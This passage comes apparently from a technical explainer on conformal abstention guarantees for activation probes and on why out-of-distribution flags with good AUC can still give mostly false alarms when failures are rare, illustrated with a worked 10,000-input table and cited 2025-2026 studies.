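If the probe returns 0.93 for "harmful", only that label remains. If it returns 0.55, both labels remain and the user abstains.

The labels kept are guaranteed to include the true one at least 90% of the time, as long as the new example and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds for any probe, but a bad probe will often keep both labels.

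An input that breaks the probe's assumptions usually breaks exchangeability too. If the new inputs come from a different source, or the same activations now have another meaning, their scores may all be larger than the 99 used to set the threshold. If the probe returns 0.999 for the wrong label, the output is still a single label with no sign of doubt. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) chooses abstention thresholds on held-out data and disclaims any conformal guarantee under distribution shift or without exchangeability.

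Choosing calibration examples similar to the new input can help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have different error rates. *Entropy Alone* cites work that does this for next-word prediction. But if similarity is measured by closeness in activation space, the method relies on nearby activations having the same meaning, and a conditional shift changes that.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 1% of them break the probe's assumptions, the probe could be wrong on all of those and still meet the guarantee.

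Some methods instead control the error rate among the answers a system gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this for systems that either return a single response or abstain. Controlling this rate is closer to what most users want, but a strict limit can leave many inputs unanswered. The SIFT detector by Mohammad and colleagues had to abstain on 51% of the reasoning it examined to maintain its guarantee. When SIFT and a simple combination of detectors each answered on 70% of cases, they were statistically indistinguishable.

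### How often an alarm is right

Even a good flag can produce mostly false alarms if the failures are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs break a tool's assumption, and a flag detects 90% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption broken | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Assumption holds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

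Of the 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise this to 48%. If the assumption failed on 10% of inputs instead of 1%, 67% of the original flag's alarms would be correct. AUC does not depend on how common failures are, so a developer cannot tell from AUC alone how often a flag's alarms will be correct.

Some published flags are far from these rates. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a tool that explains patterns in data recorded over time and flags inputs that are far from its learned concepts. With a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar inputs, it also flagged an average of 72% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, only 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

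A flag also gives little information about what is wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several flags on small photographs. The flags separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image largely overlapped. A reviewer would still have to find out whether, for example, an image had been manipulated or just came from a different collection.

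For some uses, it is enough for 15% of alarms to be correct. Reviewing 585 inputs to find 90 failures takes much less work than reviewing all 10,000, and only about 0.1% of the inputs without an alarm are failures, compared with 1% overall. But this calculation assumes that the flag detects 90% of the failures that occur in practice. If half of them are conditional shifts with ordinary activations, the flag catches only 5% of that half, the same as its false alarm rate. It then detects about 47 of the 100 failures, and about 9% of its alarms are correct.
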